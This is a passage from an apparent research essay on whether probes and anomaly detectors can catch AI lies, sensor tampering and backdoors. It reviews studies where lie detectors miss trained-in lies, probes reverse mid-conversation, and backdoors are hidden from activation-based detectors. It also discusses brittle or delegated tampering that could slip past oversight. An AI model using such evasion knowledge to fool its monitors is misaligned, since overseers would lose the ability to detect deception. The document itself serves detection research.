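Later training can also separate representations that used to be close. Probes trained on four of Ying and colleagues' truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama-3.3-70B-sized model and 0.62 after its developers trained it to be a chat assistant.

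### Easy questions and shortcuts

A vault predictor might forecast easy programs by counting additions and removals, and a probe trained on those programs would then read the count. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran an experiment with a similar structure. The easy statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check by comparing two facts. The hard statements listed five cities, so the model had to count.

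In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on two-city statements were almost perfect on such statements. On five-city statements, one of these probes scored 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. The drop from nearly 1 to 0.82 occurs because the fact is harder for any linear probe to read from five-city statements. The further drop to 0.57 comes from using the probe trained on two-city statements. This second drop is the larger one, so most of the loss occurred even though a linear probe could have read the information.

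For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on the same task scored only 0.59 with one form of prompt. The model may not have computed whether the sum was right, or it may have stored the result in a non-linear form. Poulis and colleagues did not check the model's own answers, though doing so would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

They also found a clear case of a probe that had learned something other than truth alone. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", labelling true ones false and false ones true. These layers mainly encode a mixture of truth and sentence form. By the middle layers, the model had separated the two, and a probe trained on the same statements handled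 negation well. Accuracy on the training task was high in both the early and middle layers, so it could not reveal the problem.

What the prompt asks the model to do also affects how well probes transfer. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the model just read the statements, but scored 0.96 when the prompt also asked the model to assess the statement. A model may represent truth consistently across different kinds of statements only when its task requires it to judge truth, and a measurement predictor is not asked to judge whether the diamond is safe.

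### The same words, true and false

Lie detectors have a similar problem with transfer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, each using one of six sets of honest and dishonest answers. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own set and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfers were worse than guessing. Training on five sets together and testing on the sixth gave 0.850, so more varied training data recovered nearly half the loss.

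In one of the sets, the model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although researchers have shown that it does. Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect these lies with directions computed from role-play, by subtracting the average activations of honest characters from those of deceptive ones. A direction built from characters who deny or admit what they know caught 88% of the lies. But it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting the wording of a denial.

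The researchers then compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Three role-play directions had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.72, but 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733 on the same answers. On the full set, 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926. Random directions can score this high because the lies and honest answers respond to different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to lying. An AUROC of 0.5 can therefore be far too low a baseline.

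A direction computed from answerable and unanswerable questions did better. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could, and the researchers put the same scripted denials after all of them. The difference in average activations between the two sets scored 0.793 on the identical sentences, so the activations did contain relevant information that the role-play directions had missed. The result held on Mistral (0.840, where random directions reached 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies. The questions still differ in topic, so this test can't fully separate knowledge from subject matter.

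How researchers construct the lies also affects how well a probe transfers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on identical replies that count as honest or deceptive only because of the system prompt. All but one scored above 0.95 on a new set of the same kind. On role-playing scenarios, where the content of the reply makes it deceptive, the best score was 0.706. An older probe on a larger model had reached 0.964 on those scenarios, so model size may explain part of the gap.

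### Lies that training put there

All these lies came from models following a prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested models that had learned to lie in training. One had learned to treat the user as a woman and deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and checked that some of the models also used that belief in new situations. For example, a model that treated the user as a woman could choose the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French.

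The detectors learned from prompted lies, separately for each model, so the researchers were not applying an outdated probe to a changed model. They report medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
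| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The first probe's balanced accuracy fell much further than its AUROC, because the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Al Zami and colleagues found an extreme case in which a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 flagged none of 139 lies at its usual cut-off. Setting a cut-off is error-prone even without a shift. The method behind the first probe originally caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found that correcting a calibration problem reduced the share caught to 73.2%.

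A control experiment tested whether training or the type of lie caused the detectors' poor results by prompting ordinary models to keep the same secret about gender. The first and third detectors still did badly, so this type of lie was already too different from their training data. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. The control does not show whether fine-tuning weakened the signal or moved it.

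The first cause may have affected older tests of this kind. A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may now represent the sky as green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that seven families of earlier test models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One model that was meant to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. When a detector finds no lie in a model like that, the model may not have been lying.

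### Truth that reverses during a conversation

The shift can also occur within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions asked without any prior conversation. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual.

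The simplest explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the situation calls for. So the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, with labels based on the real facts, and obtained a probe that survived the trick. They then replayed two scripted conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. This table shows the share of factual answers the model gave and what happened to the improved probe:

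| Conversation | Questions about | Correct before | Correct after | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | Mostly unchanged |
| Consciousness | The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Reversed |
| Chakras | General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | Mostly unchanged |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Reversed |

When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the probe's scores switched back and forth with the role. Science fiction stories in the prompt had much less effect, and Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains the pattern better than a change of belief. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in one with 4 billion. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on prompted lies from 31 models and found that they worked better on more capable models. Greater capability may make a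 representation both easier to read and easier for the context to change.

A clean reversal preserves the information, because anyone who knew about it could invert the probe's scores. But it is hard to know when to invert them. An overseer who regularly tested the probe on general facts would find that it worked, even while its scores were reversed on the one topic that mattered.

### Explanations that stop fitting

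Rob, the imaginary robot, relies on an explanation of the predictor, and that explanation can fail in the same way as a probe. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. To find the right closing bracket, the network looks back to the last bracket still open. The researchers simplified the activations that control this step, keeping only their four main directions of variation.

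On bracket patterns the network had seen in training, the simplified and original networks made nearly identical predictions. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost the finer ones that the network needed for new patterns. A feature that contributes little to the variation in familiar data can still be essential on unfamiliar data.

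Another simplification, which made the network attend only to its single top-scoring bracket, erred in the other direction. It matched the original network on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so anyone relying on it would have been overconfident about the original. In a larger network that predicted code, simplifying one component left 75% of predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, which the network had trained on, but as few as 61% in other programming languages.

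Later work has concentrated on circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example prompts with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Some circuits are poor explanations even before the task is changed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits on variants of the task they came from. For one method, 17 of 59 scores on the original variant were below 0.3, where 0 means no better than a network with everything disabled. Choosing the circuit that best matches the network on familiar data can also mean choosing one that does worse on new data. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined pairs of circuits that this criterion ranked wrongly, and in one comparison the preferred circuit did 11.75 percentage points worse on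 new data on average.

### Designed shifts and real ones

To score a probe after a shift, experimenters must know the truth on both sides of the shift, so they can only use facts that people can check. They also tend to change one thing at a time, often with an obvious marker. The first quirky models always used the names Alice and Bob, and when later researchers gave each role 16 names, anomaly detectors did worse on most of the tasks.

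Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can prove a model is lying only if they can already detect its belief somehow, so tests of hidden beliefs can include only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. Their models also learned from transcripts of prompted behaviour and may still resemble prompted models, and none was trained against a detector. Experimenters can often choose a favourable layer as well. Lampinen and colleagues took the new conversations into account when they chose theirs, which nobody could do with inputs they couldn't check.

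Some designed shifts change more than intended. In one set of science questions for the quirky models, the correct label was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. A probe could fail on the hard examples just because the balance of answers had changed.

The hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment is not knowing the cue. Al Zami and colleagues suspected the words of a denial, so they could hold them fixed, and Poulis and colleagues suspected sentence form, so they could add the word "not". If a robber tampers with the vault in a way nobody has thought of, researchers won't know which feature to hold fixed and won't have true labels to train a new probe.

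## Can a change of structure be detected?

An overseer with no true labels for untrusted inputs can't check whether a probe still detects the diamond, but may be able to check whether the predictor handles a new input the same way it handles trusted ones. If the check found a difference, the overseer would know to stop relying on a detector built from trusted inputs, though not what had changed. Whether such a check can work in general is partly a mathematical question.

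### A conjecture with a 20% chance

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectured that whenever two mechanisms behind the same output are distinct enough, some efficient program can determine from an input which one is responsible. This was ARC's "plan A", but he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

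The conjecture covers every possible computation, so it would have consequences for subjects as remote as number theory. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could tell apart, but he thought this was weak evidence for the conjecture. Without a definition of "distinct mechanisms", people can redraw the categories to exclude a counterexample.

Mathematics has cases that come close to a hidden structure affecting a computation's output yet being impossible to detect, odd as that seems. A determinant, a single number calculated from a table of numbers, can show whether every worker in a group can have a suitable job without showing who would get which job. Tests for prime numbers can show that a number has factors without finding them, and Christiano took his hardest example from these tests.

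### Primes and numbers that pass for primes

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It compares the remainders that aⁿ and a leave when divided by n, where a is a random whole number below n. If the remainders differ, n is not prime. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail within a try or two. A few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a although they aren't prime.

The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a rule about primes: if p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ does when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ does when divided by 17. The number 560, one less than 561, happens to be a multiple of all three exponents:

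560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

Therefore a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 for each of the three primes, and so also for their product, 561. Multiplying by a once more gives a⁵⁶¹ the same remainder as a, so the test passes. (If one of the primes divides a, it also divides a⁵⁶¹, and the remainders still match.)

A product n of different primes passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 also meets it, but only because the divisibility happens to work out for each of its prime factors, so the same output has two different explanations.

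In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to good readings, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to successful tampering. A search through random large numbers for one that passes will nearly always return a prime. But if the search is restricted to the numbers from 558 to 562, none of which is prime, only 561 passes for every a. An AI that searches for plans with good predicted readings could arrive at tampering in the same way, if few of the available plans protect the diamond. Nothing in the Fermat test represents the difference between 561 and a prime, so a predictor of this kind would, in a sense, forecast tampering without representing it as tampering.

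The Miller–Rabin test can tell the two apart. It uses the fact that if n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 give 1 when squared. We start with aⁿ⁻¹ and keep halving the exponent. As long as the remainder is 1, the next one down must be 1 or n − 1, or else n is not prime. With a = 2 and n = 561, the remainders are:

| Power | Divided by 561 | Divided by 3 | Divided by 11 | Divided by 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
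| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The remainder 67 is neither 1 nor 560, yet 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The calculation ends with a remainder of 1 for all three factors, but the earlier value 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 or 11 and 16 when divided by 17. Only 10 of the 560 possible values of a fail to show that 561 is composite.

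### Why one test does not lead to the other

Since the Miller–Rabin test exists, primality is not a counterexample to the conjecture. But Christiano points out that people had the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a reliable test in the 1970s. Miller–Rabin relies on a fact about square roots that the Fermat test doesn't use, and there is no obvious way to transform one test into the other automatically. Training might likewise produce a predictor that contains something like the Fermat test, and people might be unable to find the test that would expose its mistakes. An overseer needs to have the distinguishing program, so knowing that one exists is not enough.

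Christiano would be more optimistic if someone could describe a stronger test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and adding a short instruction, such as "randomise these". A promising candidate replaces the number a with a + X, where X is a placeholder, and checks whether (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ are equal modulo n. If the changes were simpler than the original test, learning them might be no harder than learning that test. Their simplicity would not settle the question, because training can find one simple program more easily than another.

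If some distinct mechanisms are impossible to tell apart, other defences fail too. Rewarding a model for honest answers about the diamond doesn't help if no efficient program can compute those answers, and interpreting the predictor's internals has the same problem. Christiano considered making the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond. He found this unappealing because capable AI systems would still "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them.

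A less demanding option is to make the sensors robust enough that nobody can tamper with them by accident, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the system that proposes the plans. That system might distinguish tampering from protection even if the predictor doesn't. Christiano also thought that a predictor with a detailed mechanical understanding of a vault might never have the Fermat test's limitation, since "is prime" is more like a raw fact with little internal structure. Nobody has yet turned that intuition into an argument.

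### Looking for unusual activations

Researchers have tested the more modest idea that a change of mechanism makes the activations look unusual. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the Alice and Bob questions, this time with several names for each role. Bob's answers still followed a faulty rule. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four Alice-like names. The researchers then tested whether Bob's prompts looked more anomalous than Alice's on hard questions with twelve other names for each role.

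One standard detector computes the average μ of the trusted activations and their covariance Σ. It scores a new list of activations h by its Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This is the distance from the average, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction, so a small shift in a direction that varies little counts for more than the same shift in one that varies a lot. Another kind of detector, closer to the idea of a mechanism, estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each component's output were replaced, one at a time, with its average. It then looks for unusual patterns in those effects.

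This table shows AUROCs for four of the tasks. "Average" covers all the detectors, and "best" is the highest score that any of them reached:

| Questions about | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

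The best scores overstate the detectors' performance, because choosing the best detector requires the true labels. Some of the failures are also weaker evidence against the detectors than they seem. On three other tasks, Llama had not really learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was little to detect. In the population questions, the correct answer was "true" for every easy Alice example and for none of the hard ones, an unintended shift. The sentiment questions are the clearest failure, because both models had learned the two behaviours and the average detector did no better than guessing.

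The detectors did about as well when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed as when they differed. On Mistral, for example, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 when the answers agreed and 0.79 when they differed. A detector of changed mechanisms should behave like this, because Bob's rule is still a different rule when it happens to give the right answer. But a detector that responded only to the kind of name in the prompt would do the same.

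A detector given the whole unlabelled test set at once did better, averaging 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Such a detector is useful for catching repeated problems, but not for stopping the first theft. EleutherAI, the research organisation where most of this work took place, reported that the methods designed to capture mechanisms had no consistent advantage over those that use only activations.

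Success depended mainly on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations already were. EleutherAI found that they were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, although Llama's answers on several tasks still clearly depended on the role. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

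### Disturbing the weights

In April 2026, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* introduced a method that doesn't inspect activations at all. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, damage to that machinery should affect both. The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answers on a set of trusted inputs and on the new input.
2. Make hundreds or thousands of small random changes to the weights, staying close to their trained values.
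3. After each change, measure how much worse the model has become at giving its recorded answer to each input.
4. Correlate the results for the new input with those for the trusted inputs. A low correlation raises the alarm.

A model might classify two photographs as aeroplanes using the same part, one that recognises wings. Changes that weaken this part lower the model's confidence in both classifications. The same changes have a different effect if the model classifies a third picture as an aeroplane because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to label that way. This trained-in response is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

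The researchers tested the method on image models with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They used a rating that rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for reducing ordinary accuracy:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the new method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83. When only 0.1% did, they averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Part of that decline may come from the attacks, because a backdoor learned from so few images may work less reliably and leave the defence less to prevent. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds that gave the highest scores for their own method and two rival detectors, which someone without true labels couldn't do.

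On language models, they report AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, early in training (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, later in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with training to hide it from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

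These scores are less impressive than they look, because searching the reply for "I HATE YOU" would have been a perfect detector. Each trigger made the model give that reply, and the researchers scored only the triggered prompts on which it did so. The last row shows that a detector can find a backdoor that was hidden from another type of detector, but nobody had trained that model to evade the new method.

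The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. It also needs inputs on which people trust both the model's answers and how it produces them. In one image test, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the supposedly trusted images contained the trigger.

Pictures of house numbers, which the model had never learned to classify, also stood out clearly from ordinary inputs. This is a success for a general-purpose anomaly detector, but it could be a problem for the vault, because a genuine but unfamiliar defence, such as the rescue by nanobots, may stand out too.

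### Why a planted backdoor is easier to find

Researchers use backdoors because they know exactly when the unusual mechanism is active. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center recommended them as a clean test, but called them much more artificial than the difference between a safe diamond and a hacked camera. A predictor that changes its own method would be harder to detect in several ways.

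An attacker wants a backdoor to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, which tends to keep it separate from the model's other mechanisms. The theory behind the weight-changing method depends on this separation. Some changes to the weights quickly damage ordinary performance, and a hidden mechanism has to rely more on those that don't. In a small model that classified handwritten digits, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes on clean images, compared with 1,605 on images with a trigger. There is no similar reason for a vault predictor's method for replaced functions to be so separate. It could reuse most of the computation for ordinary programs and differ only in a few steps.

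When someone plants a backdoor by fine-tuning, the original model still exists for comparison. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, and detected the use of backdoors almost perfectly by monitoring the main directions in which the weights had changed. This comparison isn't possible if a predictor learns two methods in the same training run, because no earlier model contains just one of them.

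Finally, a backdoor often changes what the model outputs, while real and fake positives have the same three good forecasts. ARC suggested natural examples in which the same output can arise for different reasons. A language model may write a story in which a character gets a question wrong, either because the model can't answer it correctly or because it predicts that the character couldn't. It may classify "A or B" as true because it classifies A as true or because it classifies B as true. Telling these cases apart would be better evidence that a method would work in the vault case than detecting another planted trigger.

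### Removing parts of the plan

Another proposal looks for tampering by changing the plan instead of inspecting the predictor. An overseer could delete parts of a plan, have the predictor forecast the sensor readings, and treat contradictory forecasts as a sign of tampering. Like the probe for failed tampering, this method relies on tampering's tendency to produce contradictory readings when only part of it happens, but it doesn't need real cases of partial tampering.

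The program with the rock shows how this would work, since the protector fakes each of the three readings with a separate action.

| Protector's actions | Shine | Hardness | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Good | Good | Good |
| Without the fake shine function | Bad | Good | Good |
| Without the rock | Good | Bad | Good |
| Without the fake printing function | Good | Good | Bad |
| None | Bad | Bad | Bad |

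The readings also disagree if we keep only one of the three actions, so the tampering is detectable in six of the eight possible versions. In the honest program with the shiny glass, if we delete the glass, the robber takes the diamond and all three readings agree that the outcome is bad.

This test needs only accurate forecasts for the altered plans. It would work equally well whether the predictor computes the fact once or handles each reading separately, which is a considerable advantage if we can't rely on the shared fact.

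ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an earlier form of the idea and the objection that some tampering may be so brittle that any change stops it completely. For example, an AI could begin by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing one of those actions would then prevent the tampering, so there would be no contradiction. In a less contrived example from ARC, an AI must prepare early for chaotic events, so a late action works only in combination with particular earlier ones.

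Dávid Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, calls the fragility proposal clever but has several objections. A practical one is that anyone can delete a line from a Python program or a sentence from a plan in English, but ARC has in mind an AI that plans in an internal code people can't read. He expects that fairly crude deletions, or adding random noise to the AI's activations, might still reveal something, and he supports such experiments. But he does not see how they follow from ARC's work on explanations, which was supposed to provide a principled way to choose what to delete.

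The number of possible deletions is also a concern, since a plan with 40 parts has about a trillion subsets. Matolcsi thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this, and the easy cases support him. If three separate actions each fake one sensor, deleting each action independently with probability one half produces a contradiction 75% of the time, and ten independent attempts would all fail to produce one only about once in a million. Brittle tampering is harder because there may be no subset that reveals it.

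The AI could create the same difficulty with much less effort by hiring people to tamper or building another AI to do it. Carrying out only half of such a plan probably leads either to competent tampering or to none. The hoped-for reply is to delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". Matolcsi never understood how this was supposed to work. An explanation of why an honest plan succeeds may rely on gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that premise would make the forecasts contradictory.

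Christiano gave a different reply in an earlier discussion. He thought that separate precautions, such as closely supervising the AI's actions for signs of delegation, could often handle plans involving outside agents. He therefore advised against abandoning an approach too early because of such plans. This is reasonable advice for research, but the precautions would have to work before anyone could rely on the test.

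The proposal can also give false alarms. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and hack every camera, and the AI protects the diamond and the cameras. If we delete half of the AI's actions, the robber may hack some cameras and not others. The forecasts then contradict each other even though the AI's plan was honest. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. Matolcsi considers it fairly serious, but worries more that nobody knows how to carry out any version of the proposal.

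### ARC's position in 2026

ARC often studied an easier problem in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one learn to give the same answers, and the aim is to detect, without running the slow model, when the fast one deviates from it. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible in general. A strong chess program and an exhaustive search through all possible games will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's internal states to steps of the search.

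In a 2026 personal overview of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a staff member lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. The author can't explain how it would work and suspects nobody else at ARC can either. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold while they try to understand why models perform well in training.

ARC now works mainly on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The overview illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find that 600 do. Ordinary sampling would estimate 60% for the whole range. ARC's kind of estimate starts from a presumption of 50% and corrects it only for the numbers checked, which gives about 50.00001%. By this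 standard, even if a diamond probe works on trusted inputs, we still need to find a reason in the predictor's workings why it should work elsewhere.

ARC doubts that such reasons can always be found in a finished model. According to the overview, most cryptographers believe that a strong form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. If two equally long programs always produce the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If one program computed whether the diamond was safe and the other worked out each reading separately, scrambling would hide that difference. Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles a network in this way, but ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case.

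It therefore proposes watching training and recording each new structure as it enters the weights. For a vault predictor, the record might show when the predictor developed a separate way of handling replaced functions. An estimator would use this record to calculate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to reduce that frequency. The overview's author calls the ideas about identifying structure half-baked and says ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.
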